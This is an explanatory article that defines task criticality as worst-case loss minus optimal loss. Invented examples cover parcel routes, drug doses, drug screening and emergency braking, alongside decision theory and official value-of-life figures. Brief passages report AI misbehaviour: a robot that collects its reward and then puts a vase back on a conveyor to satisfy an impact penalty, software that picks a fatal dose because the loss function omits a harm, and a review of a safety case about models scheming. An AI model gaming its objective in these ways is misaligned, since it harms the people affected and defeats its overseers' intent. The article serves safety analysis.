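# Task criticality as worst-case loss minus optimal loss: safety-critical tasks, optimisation tasks and the oversight each needs

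## What task criticality measures

Task criticality measures how much can go wrong when a person or machine does a task badly. Safety engineers and AI researchers use it to decide how closely to check a piece of work. This has become a practical question for organisations that give AI systems more work than they can check. Many definitions of the term are verbal, but it can also be defined as the loss from the task's worst possible outcome minus the loss from its best.

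Two examples with invented figures show how task criticality is calculated. A parcel company plans a day's delivery routes. The best plan costs £10,000 in fuel, wages and refunds for late parcels, and the worst plan the planner could send out costs £14,000, so the criticality is the difference, £4,000. A hospital sets the dose of a drug for one patient. The right dose has a loss of £0, and the worst dose kills the patient, which the hospital counts as a loss of £2,000,000. The criticality is therefore £2,000,000, or 500 times that of the routes. Most people would let software plan the routes with occasional checks, but would want a pharmacist to check the dose.

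### Outcomes, losses and the formula

An *outcome* is a way the task can end, including its effects on people and systems outside it. The noise of a van at five in the morning belongs to the outcome of route planning, although the company pays nothing for it. A *loss* is a number for how bad an outcome is for the people whose interests count. The *optimal loss*, L_opt, is the loss of the best outcome the task allows. The *worst-case loss*, L_worst, is the loss of the worst outcome that whoever does the task could bring about. Criticality is then

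$$C = L_{\text{worst}} - L_{\text{opt}}$$

The *regret* of an outcome *o* is its loss minus the optimal loss, L(*o*) − L_opt. If the planner sends out a plan that costs £11,500, the regret is £1,500. C is the largest regret the task allows. L_opt is the same for every outcome, so the outcome with the highest loss also has the highest regret, L_worst − L_opt. Regret therefore ranges from zero for the best outcome to C for the worst.

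Unavoidable costs do not affect C. If a rise in fuel prices adds £3,000 to every plan, the losses run from £13,000 to £17,000 and C is still £4,000. That seems right for deciding how much to check, because no checker could have saved the £3,000. But C also doesn't show how large the losses are. A rescue operation that loses £50 million at best and £52 million at worst has a C of £2 million, the same as the drug dose.

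*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who delegates a risky decision to an AI whose objective may not match the designer's. The designer can limit how often the AI acts and how much information it gets. The paper keeps the best-case and worst-case payoffs as two separate numbers and works out which pairs the designer can reach. The designer then chooses how bad a worst case to accept in exchange for a better best case, a trade-off that a single difference would hide. For the same reason, it is useful to report the two losses alongside C.

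### Wald's losses and Savage's regret

The parts of the formula come from statistical decision theory, which treats drawing a conclusion from data as a choice with consequences. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) assigned a non-negative loss to each final decision under each possible true state of affairs, with zero loss for a correct decision. When a correct decision exists, the optimal loss is zero, so Wald's losses are already regrets, meaning losses minus the optimal loss.

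One of Wald's examples is the inspection of a batch of manufactured goods. The inspector looks at a sample and must accept or reject the batch without knowing the proportion *p* of defective units. The right decision is to accept the batch if *p* is below a threshold *p*₀ and reject it if *p* is above. Accepting a bad batch costs *c*₁(*p* − *p*₀), rejecting a good one costs *c*₂(*p*₀ − *p*), and the right decision costs nothing. Wald did not compute a criticality for this task, but it follows from these losses. The worst mistakes are to accept a batch in which every unit is defective and to reject one with no defects, so C is the larger of *c*₁(1 − *p*₀) and *c*₂*p*₀. If, for illustration, the threshold is 5% and both constants are £100,000, these losses are £95,000 and £5,000, so C is £95,000.

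Wald also gave a rule, called minimax, for choosing a procedure when nobody knows which state holds. It picks the procedure whose largest *risk* across all the states is smallest, where risk is the expected loss plus the expected cost of collecting the observations. He thought this reasonable when the states have no probabilities or the experimenter does not know them. In a paper with the same title as the book, *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) had already proved that minimax procedures exist under rather weak conditions.

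Wald's worst case is milder than L_worst because he averages the loss over possible samples before taking the maximum, whereas L_worst involves no averaging. If a dosing procedure kills one patient in a million, those deaths add £2 to its expected loss, but its worst-case loss is the full £2,000,000 for a death.

Wald was more cautious about putting deaths and money on one scale, as the formula does. He noted that some errors cause deaths and others lose money, and that when the kinds differ so completely, it may be better to set a separate limit on the probability of one kind. An assessor who refuses to put a monetary value on a death cannot compute criticality (C) for the drug dose, but could instead limit the probability of a fatal error.

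The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1951 that the minimax rule should run on regret, meaning the gap between what a decision cost and what the best decision would have cost had the decision-maker known the circumstances. The change can reverse a choice. Suppose the planner must pick a plan the evening before, without knowing whether the motorway will close (the figures are again invented):

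| | Motorway open | Motorway closed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan by motorway | £10,000 | £14,000 |
| Plan by back roads | £12,000 | £13,000 |

A minimax rule on plain costs selects the back roads because their worst cost is £13,000, compared with £14,000 for the motorway. A minimax rule on regret selects the motorway because its largest regret is £1,000, when the road closes, while the back roads have a regret of £2,000 when the road stays open.

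The table also exposes a trap in the formula. Its figures run from £10,000 to £14,000, which looks like a criticality of £4,000. Yet no choice open to the planner can cost more than £2,000 over the alternative, and the rest of the gap is the fault of the closure. Both losses have to belong to the same circumstances. Where circumstances vary, the assessor takes the gap within each circumstance *s* and keeps the largest:

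$$C = \max_s \,[\,L_{\text{worst}}(s) - L_{\text{opt}}(s)\,]$$

The two running examples hold the circumstances fixed: one day with its orders and its traffic, and one patient.

Both minimax rules recommend an action, whereas C describes the task, taking into account every action open to whoever does it, however foolish. Savage later turned against minimax rules. In the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he listed them among "ill-founded" devices, having come to give personal probabilities the central role in statistics (Savage, 1972). His objection applies to choosing an action by its worst case, not to subtracting the optimal loss from the worst-case loss. But it does count against using C alone to decide how much to spend on checking.

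### Published formulas of the same shape

Neither Wald nor Savage wrote down C for a whole task, and no standard text seems to do so. The closest published formulas measure a single decision inside a task. *Combining AI Control Systems and Human Decision Support via Robustness and Criticality* (2024) uses one for an agent that plays the Atari game Beamrider. The formula is the agent's expected reward from following its policy (its learned rule for choosing actions) minus its expected reward after one step with the worst action. Reward is loss with the sign reversed, so this is a worst loss minus a best loss. The paper illustrates two situations with values of 2.15 and 152.65, so the number can vary widely from one moment to another. The paper also says that better formulas probably exist.

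"Best" in that formula means whatever the agent's policy would do, which may be a poor move. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers using an optimal policy as the baseline, but rejects this because finding one can be intractable. It also rejects replacing the agent's preferred action with the one the agent rates worst, because the agent may be wrong and the action may be harmless, which would make the criticality estimate too low. It uses a random action for the comparison instead. Both difficulties also apply to whole tasks, since L_opt may be unknown and an assessor who asks the AI system for its worst outcome may get an answer that is far too mild.

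Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, also apply the word "criticality" to single actions, using it to mean an action's potential for harm. Their agent asks a human operator for permission before critical actions and takes the others without asking, so the operator doesn't have to watch everything.

A formula for a whole model appears in Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. It asks for a model *h* that keeps the following quantity small:

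$$\max_\theta \,[\,R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\,]$$

θ is what the designer does not know, such as which few patients the model will be used on. R is the model's expected loss, and R* is the expected loss of the best model for that θ. The largest value of R − R* over all θ is Savage's maximum regret for a given model. C goes further by assuming the worst performance the task permits. It also uses the losses from single outcomes, whereas Varshney uses averages.

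Varshney also offers a ratio, R divided by R*, modelled on an engineer's safety factor. The ratio works poorly for criticality. It is only 1.4 for the delivery routes, and it is undefined for the drug dose because £2,000,000 would have to be divided by zero.

### The loss a model trains on

In machine learning, "loss" can also mean *training loss*, the score that an algorithm reduces as it fits a model to data. It usually measures the gap between a predicted value and the true one, for instance the squared error (*h*(*x*) − *y*)², where *x* is the information given to the model about the case, *h*(*x*) is its prediction and *y* is the true value. Varshney objects that such a number is abstract. It does not measure loss of life or of quality of life, so nobody can tell from it whether an error is harmful.

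If a model predicts a dose in milligrams, a dose 5 mg too low and a dose 5 mg too high both have a squared error of 25. But the low dose may leave an adult in pain for an hour, while the high one may kill a small child. The harm depends on the patient, *x*, which is not a separate input to the squared error. Training also reduces the average error, which may be enough for what Varshney calls Type B applications, which are low in consequence and large in scale, but not for Type A applications, which can profoundly affect people's lives.

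So a low training loss is no evidence of low criticality. C for the drug-dosing task is £2,000,000 whether a pharmacist, a spreadsheet or a language model sets the dose, as long as the fatal dose is possible.

### What the formula leaves out

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), defines criticality in words, as a task's importance together with the "severity of consequences associated with failure or suboptimal performance". A task can be important even when doing it badly has mild consequences. A parcel company would have no business without route planning, but every plan its planner could produce gets the parcels out, so C is only £4,000. The formula compares doing the task badly with doing it well, so it leaves out the loss from not doing it at all.

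The verbal definition also covers both failure and suboptimal performance without saying how to weigh them against each other. Regret measures both on one scale. A plan that costs slightly more than the best one might have a regret of £500, and a fatal dose might have a regret of £2,000,000. However, a manager can apply the verbal definition immediately, without pricing anything, and can call a task critical even when its harms are hard to price.

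C does not depend on how likely the worst outcome is, whether anyone would notice it, or whether anyone could undo it. For the drug dose, C is £2,000,000 whether a fatal error occurs once in a hundred cases or once in ten million. Tomašev and colleagues also leave these factors out of criticality, and list uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility as separate characteristics of a task.

Other definitions include some of these factors. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) scores about 250,000 conversations with an AI assistant for irreversibility, visibility to outsiders and impact, and sorts the tasks into four tiers: ephemeral (20%), operational (24%), consequential (44%) and high-stakes (12%). It gives each domain the average of its tiers on a scale from 0 to 3, with software development at 1.37 and academic coursework at 1.06. That average describes a domain's typical request. A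 domain split evenly between ephemeral and high-stakes tasks scores 1.5, and so does one split evenly between operational and consequential tasks, although only the first contains tasks that could be disastrous.

Safety engineers define criticality differently. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's written argument that an AI model is unable to scheme, or pursue hidden aims of its own. The reviewers found no criticality analysis in the argument, so they made one based on severity, exposure and controllability, guided by the car industry's safety classification. They concluded that criticality was probably high, because DeepMind had said its concern was severe harm, and exposure could also be high if staff across Google used the model to work on Search, Android and Chrome. Of the three factors, only severity has a direct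 counterpart in C.

C excludes likelihood, so safeguards that only make a loss rarer do not lower it. A second pharmacist, for example, makes a fatal dose rarer but does not change what the dose does to a patient. This exclusion is useful because if a hospital included likelihood in its criticality rating, good safeguards would lower the rating, and a manager who saw the low rating might then cut them. The drawback is that C is equally high for every task that could lead to a death, however far-fetched the route.

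Reversibility is harder to exclude from criticality, because an assessor can value the damage before or after somebody repairs it. Suppose an antidote given within the hour cuts the loss from an overdose to £20,000. If staff are certain to notice the overdose and give the antidote in time, and nothing else about the dose could cause a greater loss, the worst-case loss is £20,000. If they might not notice, the worst case is still a death and C stays at £2,000,000.

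## Listing the outcomes and writing the loss function

The losses were given in the two running examples. When they aren't, the assessor has to decide where the task begins and ends, list the ways it can turn out, note who bears each loss, and express all the losses in one unit. An error at any of these steps causes an error in C.

### Boundary, time horizon and side effects

The task's boundary determines which piece of work the assessor judges. Setting one patient's dose and running a hospital pharmacy are both tasks, but their worst cases are very different. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, tells companies to assess risk at the level of the activity that could cause harm. If work on one machine could kill someone, the company should take any precaution whose cost for that machine is proportionate to the risk, however many similar machines it owns. By the same rule, a hospital would assess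 each dose separately, because a single dose can kill. But a narrow boundary can hide small losses that add up over thousands of doses.

The time horizon should cover the effects of the work, which may outlast it by decades. A pharmacist sets a dose in two minutes, but the patient may live with kidney damage for 30 years. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, uses 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbished buildings, and 10 for regulations and most other proposals. It also discounts later losses, counting them for less than immediate ones. The standard rate is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, but the rate for effects on life and health is 1.5%. A loss of £1,000,000 in 30 years' time counts as about £356,000 at the standard rate and £640,000 at the health rate.

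Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, often have only a few outcomes to list. For surgical robots and self-driving cars, they think it is nearly impossible to list every outcome, let alone assign a loss to each. They suggest working from records of past incidents, and for surgical robots they used 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Records can't include accidents that haven't happened yet, so the assessor should also ask the people who do the work how it could go wrong.

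An outcome can include several kinds of loss, so an assessor who counts only the price of a wrecked van understates the loss from a crash. The UK government's *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal* lists seven kinds for transport accidents: pain and grief, lost economic output, medical care, material damage, police costs, insurance administration and legal costs.

Noting who bears each loss helps to find losses missing from the list. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, published by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the average cost of a workplace death at £2,264,000. The individual bears about £2,012,000 of that, the government £140,900 and the employer £111,200. An employer that counted only its own losses would record less than 5% of the total.

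It also prevents errors in counting money that only changes hands. The parcel company's costs include refunds for late parcels, but the customer gains what the company loses on a refund. HM Treasury calls such payments economic transfers, and they cancel out for society. Suppose the worst delivery plan costs the company £14,000, including £1,500 in refunds, and the late parcels cause customers £2,500 of trouble. The total loss to everyone is £14,000 − £1,500 + £2,500 = £15,000. If the best plan delivers every parcel on time for £10,000, the criticality is £5,000 for everyone together and £4,000 for the company.

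### Which changes of scale matter

Suppose an assessor replaces every loss L with *a*L + *b*, where *a* is positive. Criticality becomes

$$(aL_{\text{worst}} + b) - (aL_{\text{opt}} + b) = a\,(L_{\text{worst}} - L_{\text{opt}}) = aC$$

The constant *b* cancels out, so the assessor can set zero loss anywhere, for instance at the best outcome or at the expected loss if nobody uses the AI system. The criticalities of two tasks can be compared even if their zeros differ.

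The loss functions of two tasks must use the same unit if we want to compare the tasks' criticality. The drug dose has a criticality of £2,000,000, and the delivery routes have a criticality of £4,000, or 400,000 pence. If we compared 2,000,000 with 400,000, the dose would look five times as critical as the routes, when it is 500 times as critical.

Ranking the losses causes a different problem, because ranks put outcomes in order but the difference between two ranks doesn't measure anything. Safety standards often sort harm into severity classes, and an assessor might number these from 1 to 5. The step from 1 to 3 then equals the step from 3 to 5, although the first might be from a bruise to a broken leg and the second from a broken leg to ten deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a similar warning in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about their own formula, which subtracts society's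 ability to control AI from AI's capabilities. They treat the difference as conceptual shorthand unless both quantities have fixed definitions in a common measure.

Even pounds are an imperfect common unit, because losing £100 hurts a poor household more than a rich one. HM Treasury lets analysts multiply a group's losses by a weight. To calculate the weight, they divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power 1.3. For a group on half the national median, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so a loss of £100 counts as £246. Analysts who use the weights must also show the unweighted figures.

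### Putting deaths and money on one scale

Governments put deaths on the same scale as fuel bills by using a figure that British officials call the value of a prevented fatality and American officials call the value of a statistical life. The figure is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2,000,000 for one fewer expected death, so the value is £2,000,000. According to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, researchers find out what people would pay by asking them or by observing what they do, such as how much extra pay they want for a riskier job.

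Officials multiply the value by the number of deaths a measure would prevent and compare the result with the measure's other costs and benefits. The OECD cites a review of 115 major US regulations in which lower mortality made up 70% of the total benefits. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of such values to make decisions more consistent, which would mean spending more on safety in some areas and less in others.

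HM Treasury stresses that the figure "is not the value of a life" and is not intended for emergencies or rescues. Using it to calculate criticality stretches the figure's intended use, because L_worst is the loss if the patient actually dies. The £2,000,000 makes most sense as a rate to be multiplied later by a small probability of death. For example, if a dose has a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal, the rate justifies spending up to £2 to remove that chance.

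Official values also differ widely. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, or about £10.9 million at $1.30 to the pound. The OECD reports that New Zealand's transport agency raised its figure from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million in a single update. These differences can change which of two tasks is more critical. Suppose a mistake in one task could kill one person, and a mistake in another could lose £5 million without hurting anyone. The financial task is more critical at HSE's £2,264,000 per death, but the lethal task is more critical at the American figure. HM Treasury asks analysts to report the *switching value*, the point at which a conclusion changes. Here it is £5 million per death, so the lethal task is more critical for any reader who uses a higher figure.

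Some people object to pricing lives at all. TRL, Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, accepts in a Road Note that this may appear immoral, but warns that planners who ignore safety benefits will spend too little on road safety. HM Treasury says that leaving the value out would in effect set it at zero. These are good answers for small risks spread over many people, but they don't show that a hospital should treat one patient's death as equal to 500 days of the worst delivery plan, as the arithmetic implies.

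Another objection is that the values depend on income. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) say in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that analysts must therefore also examine how benefits and costs are distributed across populations. Otherwise, a company using local values could give the same fatal error a lower criticality in a poorer country.

Whether these values should vary with age is also contentious. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance on them and went back to one value for all ages (CPSC, 2026). The agency complained that the guidance double-counted children's lives, according to *CPSC Reverses Methodology to Measure Benefits of Safety Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Under a rule that counted children twice, a child's drug dose would have twice the criticality of an adult's.

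Under British safety law, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the 1949 judgment behind this test, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* applies the test to the net cost, after subtracting savings such as lower spending on replacement plant. So if a precaution costs £3 million for each death it prevents, an employer can't refuse it merely because £3 million is more than £2,264,000.

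### Irreversible damage

Irreversible damage can often be put on the same scale as other losses by treating it as a loss that never ends. If polluted groundwater costs a town £50,000 a year and the town can clean it up after five years, the loss is about £226,000 at a 3.5% discount rate. If nobody can ever clean it up, the loss is about £1.43 million.

Irreplaceable losses, such as the loss of a species, are harder to price. HM Treasury's officials should give a number, such as how many species a proposal would harm, when they can't put a cost in money, and describe the loss in words when they can't do that either. Criticality then has several parts, for example £40,000 and two species. A task that is worse for both money and species is more critical, but if one task is worse for money and another for species, somebody has to decide how much a species matters compared with money.

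### Three shapes of loss

Losses can rise in different ways between the best outcome and the worst. Suppose a van can leave the depot up to ten minutes late, and the worst delay costs £1,000. The loss might follow a smooth curve, such as £10 times the square of the delay in minutes, if the schedule can absorb small delays but long ones disrupt other deliveries. It might rise steadily by £100 a minute if a crew is waiting. Or it might be a step, with no loss up to four minutes and a £1,000 loss after that, because the van misses a ferry.

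| Minutes late | Smooth curve | Straight slope | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 1 | £10 | £100 | £0 |
| 3 | £90 | £300 | £0 |
| 5 | £250 | £500 | £1,000 |
| 10 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

C is £1,000 in every column, but the columns need different kinds of checking. On the smooth curve, being a minute late costs only £10, so there is little point in perfecting a nearly punctual departure. On the slope, every minute saved is worth £100. With the step, the loss depends only on catching or missing the ferry.

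The shape of the loss function can also determine which of two workers is better. Suppose one dispatcher always sends the van out five minutes late, while another is punctual on half the days and ten minutes late on the rest, so their average delay is the same. The erratic dispatcher loses an average of £500 a day in all three cases. The steady one loses £250 a day on the smooth curve, £500 on the slope and £1,000 with the ferry.

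A step is also easy to miss in testing. If the van had never left more than four minutes late, the company's records would show no loss from lateness.

### Infinite losses and hard constraints

If an assessor treats a death as an infinite loss to avoid putting a number on it, every task that could cause an avoidable death has infinite criticality, whether it could kill one person or a thousand. If someone will die whatever a rescue team does, L_worst and L_opt are both infinite, and their difference is undefined.

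Averages fail as well. Suppose a hospital can set doses in any of these ways (the figures are invented):

| Procedure | Cost per dose | Chance of a fatal dose |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | £20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Software and one pharmacist | £40 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Software and two pharmacists | £90 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Any positive chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so all the procedures come out equally bad and the pharmacists make no difference.

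A *hard constraint* avoids this. The hospital sets a limit on the chance of a fatal dose, much as Wald suggested for errors that differ completely in kind, and picks the cheapest procedure that meets it. If the limit is 1 in 500,000, the hospital uses one pharmacist. HM Treasury includes a similar check for pollution, in which officials must not only value the effects on air quality but also consider whether a proposal would break legal limits on pollutants, and include measures to prevent that.

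But a constraint still implies a price for preventing a death. If the hospital tightens its limit to 1 in 5,000,000, it needs two pharmacists, which costs an extra £50 per dose and prevents nine deaths in ten million doses, or about £56 million per death prevented. The hospital may be willing to pay this, but it should know the figure when it sets the limit. A constraint also doesn't favour procedures that are safer than the limit, and it can't be used to choose between procedures if they all break it.

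### How perspective changes the loss

A loss function also depends on whose interests it covers. Varshney illustrates this with a loan. The applicant wants approval whatever the chance of repayment, the lender wants to approve only people who are likely to repay, and society wants the lender to treat groups fairly. The losses below are invented figures for one small loan, in which the money a defaulting applicant keeps exactly offsets the damage to their credit.

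| Outcome | Applicant's loss | Lender's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Approved, defaults | £0 | £300 | £300 |
| Refused, would have repaid | £200 | £40 | £240 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | £200 | £0 | £200 |

The lender does not control whether the applicant would repay, so C is the larger of the gaps in the two cases. Counting only the lender's losses, C is £300, and the worst mistake is to approve someone who defaults. Counting only the applicant's losses, C is £200, and the worst mistake is any refusal. When the two sets of losses are added, the wrong decision costs £240 if the applicant would have repaid and £100 if not, so C is £240 and the worst mistake is to refuse someone who would have repaid.

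The sum still omits fairness, which cannot be judged from a single loan. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a real model for approving solar panel loans to poor people in rural India. The data included surnames, which in that region strongly indicate religion and caste. Using them raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair. Removing them did not guarantee fairness, because other facts about an applicant may also correlate with religion and caste.

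The proposed remedy is a constraint on the whole set of decisions. For example, the expected loss for a protected group may be at most 1.25 times the expected loss for everyone else. If the lender's decisions lead to an average loss of £30 for a protected caste and £20 for everyone else, the ratio is 1.5 and the model fails. To include society's interest, the assessor has to widen the task's boundary from one loan to all the loans.

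### How wrong the written loss can be

No written loss function is exact, but a small error does limited damage. Let a *policy* be a rule for doing the task, such as a method of choosing delivery routes. L(π) is the true expected loss of policy π, and W(π) is the loss according to the assessor's written function. Suppose the two differ by at most *e* for every policy. If π̂ is the policy with the lowest written loss and π* is the one with the lowest true loss, then

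$$L(\hat\pi) \le W(\hat\pi) + e \le W(\pi^*) + e \le L(\pi^*) + 2e$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because π̂ minimises the written loss. So the true loss of π̂ is at most 2*e* above the optimal loss.

Suppose *e* is £200. One set of routes costs £10,000 but appears to cost £10,200, and another costs £10,390 but appears to cost £10,190. The company chooses the second set and spends £390 more than it needed to, just inside the limit of £400.

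An error that is the same for every policy, such as a forgotten fuel surcharge on all routes, does no harm because the ranking of policies stays the same. Errors do harm when they vary enough between policies to change the ranking. If the error for every outcome is at most *e*, the criticality calculated from the written loss function is within 2*e* of the true value, because L_worst and L_opt can each be wrong by at most *e*.

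### When a severe outcome is missing

The guarantee depends on the words "for every policy", and an omitted outcome can break that condition. Suppose a hospital's written loss for a painkiller counts only pain, and the assessor forgot that a high dose can stop a patient's breathing:

| Dose | Written loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | £200 | £200 |
| 10 mg | £50 | £50 |
| 20 mg | £0 | £2,000,000 |

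Nurses have only ever given 5 mg and 10 mg, and the written loss is exactly right for those doses. An assessor who checked it against hospital records might conclude that *e* is close to zero. But software that minimises the written loss will choose 20 mg, and the regret is £1,999,950. The inequality still holds, because the true *e* is £2,000,000, but it only guarantees a loss within £4,000,000 of the optimum, which is useless here. The criticality calculated from the written loss is £200.

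The software chose the fatal dose because the loss function left out the harm. Omitting a harm makes the options that cause it appear to have a low loss. A program that searches for low-loss options will tend to find them, and the better it searches, the more likely it is to do so.

Omissions can also be deliberate. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on deaths from fine particles and ozone, which the American Thoracic Society's *How Much Is A Life Worth?* describes as essentially dropping the value of a life to zero. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) reports that the agency had previously used about $11.7 million per life and would now look only at what pollution standards cost companies. A loss function that includes only companies' costs is lowest when there are no standards.

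A rare outcome can be missing from the list without much effect on *e*. Leaving out a death that occurs once in a million doses barely changes the expected loss, so the chosen policy may still be nearly the best on average, but the written criticality is wrong by almost the full £2,000,000. An assessor therefore can't use average losses to show that the list is complete.

The hospital can recover a useful guarantee by limiting the software to doses whose losses it has checked. If the hospital allows only 5 mg and 10 mg, the software chooses 10 mg, and the 2*e* bound holds with a small *e*. But the bound is then relative only to the permitted doses, so if 12 mg would have been safe and relieved more pain, the patient misses that extra relief.

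## Choosing what the worst outcome is compared with

Subtracting the optimal loss can mislead even when the loss function is complete and accurate. The difference is the sum of the harm a bad result would do and the gain it would forgo, and most people treat the two differently. The drug dose example doesn't show this problem because the best a dose can do there is leave the patient unharmed.

### Separating harm from forgone gain

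The *baseline loss*, L_base, is the expected loss if nobody uses the AI system and present practice continues. Adding it to the formula and subtracting it again splits criticality into two parts:

$$C = (L_{\text{worst}} - L_{\text{base}}) + (L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{opt}})$$

L_worst − L_base is the most harm the task can do compared with carrying on as before. L_base − L_opt is the most it can improve on present practice.

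In the following task, again with invented figures, nearly all of C is forgone gain. A drug company owns a library of chemical compounds that it has no plans to examine. An AI system could pick compounds for chemists to test in the laboratory. At best, the chemists find a drug worth £100 million, so L_opt is −£100 million (a gain is a negative loss). At worst, they spend £1 million on compounds that do nothing. No patient takes anything until later safety tests and trials, which are separate tasks. If the company leaves the library alone, it gains and loses nothing, so L_base is £0. C is £1 million − (−£100 million) = £101 million.

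That is about 50 times the criticality of the drug dose. A manager who allocated checking in proportion to C would give nearly all of it to the laboratory, where the worst possible result is a wasted £1 million. The table assumes that pharmacists now make a fatal dosing error once in a million doses, which gives a baseline loss of £2, and that the parcel company's present plans cost £10,500 on average.

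| Task | Possible harm | Possible gain | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes | £3,500 | £500 | £4,000 |
| Drug dose | £1,999,998 | £2 | £2,000,000 |
| Drug screening | £1,000,000 | £100,000,000 | £101,000,000 |

Changing the baseline moves money between the two middle columns but does not change C. Suppose the company's chemists already screen the library by hand, and the company expects to make £40 million from this. L_base is then −£40 million, and the possible harm rises to £41 million. An AI system that replaced the chemists and found nothing would cost the company the £40 million it expected to make, plus the wasted £1 million.

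Philosophers have faced this problem when defining harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a case where Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than if he had received the clubs, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him. It sounds much less odd if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season. In their definition, an event harms someone only if it causes that person's utility, a number for how well things turn out, to fall below a default. They leave the default open and accept that reasonable people will disagree about it. L_base serves as the default in the split.

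Whether forgone gain should count for less than harm is a moral question. If the missed drug would have saved lives, the patients who die without it lose as much as patients who die from a wrong dose. Someone who weighs forgone gain and harm equally can use C as it stands, but anyone else needs to know how much of C comes from each.

### When doing nothing is the worst outcome

The baseline for the drug library was that nothing happens, but this baseline fails for emergency braking. A car is travelling at 70 mph towards a stationary lorry. The loss is £0 if the braking system stops the car in time and £2,000,000 if it doesn't, because the driver dies. When nothing happens, the car hits the lorry, so L_base equals L_worst. The possible harm is therefore zero, and the whole £2,000,000 counts as possible gain. This baseline implies that the system can only do good, but engineers would call the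 task safety-critical because a single failure can kill the driver.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same difficulty in the design of AI agents. An impact regulariser is a penalty that grows as the agent's surroundings depart from a baseline, which is often the state that would result if the agent did nothing. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will probably crash. Starting the comparison from the moment the agent takes over doesn't help either, because the car may already be moving. Lindner et al. suggest basing the comparison on a policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible.

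An assessor usually has an easier job, because present practice has a record. Suppose drivers in this kind of emergency brake in time in 99 cases out of 100. The expected loss per emergency is 1% of £2,000,000, or £20,000. The possible harm is now £1,980,000 and the possible gain is £20,000, which fits the common view of the task. The £20,000 has to be the average for emergencies of this kind, because the losses in a subtraction must belong to the same circumstances. An average over all driving would be far lower.

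Present practice includes any protection already in place. Suppose the car has an older automatic brake, and the driver and brake together fail once in 1,000 emergencies. The manufacturer wants to replace the brake with a cheaper one, and the driver and new brake together would fail once in 200.

| Arrangement | Failures | Expected loss per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 1 in 100 | £20,000 |
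| Driver and cheaper brake | 1 in 200 | £10,000 |
| Driver and old brake | 1 in 1,000 | £2,000 |

The cheaper brake halves the expected loss compared with the driver alone, but multiplies it by five compared with the car as it is now. If the assessor leaves existing protection out of the baseline, removing that protection appears to cause no loss.

L_base is also a forecast, so today's conditions can't replace it. If a patient's kidneys are failing and we compare next month's condition with today's, we would blame an AI system for a decline that ordinary care couldn't have prevented. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports a related fault, in which agents whose penalty used the starting state as its baseline interfered with changes that would have happened anyway.

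A baseline that works for an assessor may still be a bad target for a machine. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If a penalty also pushes the robot towards the state that inaction would have produced, the robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

### Disagreements about the baseline

People can still disagree about a baseline that has been stated. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but it would hit the other car in 8. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car.

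The manufacturer says the only alternative was to do nothing, and that compared with doing nothing, the fence raised Bob's utility by 0.5. Bob says he could have swerved round the obstacle if the car had alerted him, and that compared with swerving, the fence lowered his utility by 0.5. The paper shows that they disagree about which alternatives were available, but it doesn't decide between them. For an assessor, present practice would be people driving themselves, so the relevant evidence is how often drivers avoid such collisions, and Bob's confidence in his own driving is not much use as evidence of that.

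The paper also describes a system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall but misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital might reply that using the system was the best policy. Both positions are consistent with the split. Patients are better off on average because the system's expected loss is below L_base, but the possible harm to any one patient is still large, since L_worst − L_base is almost the full loss of a death.

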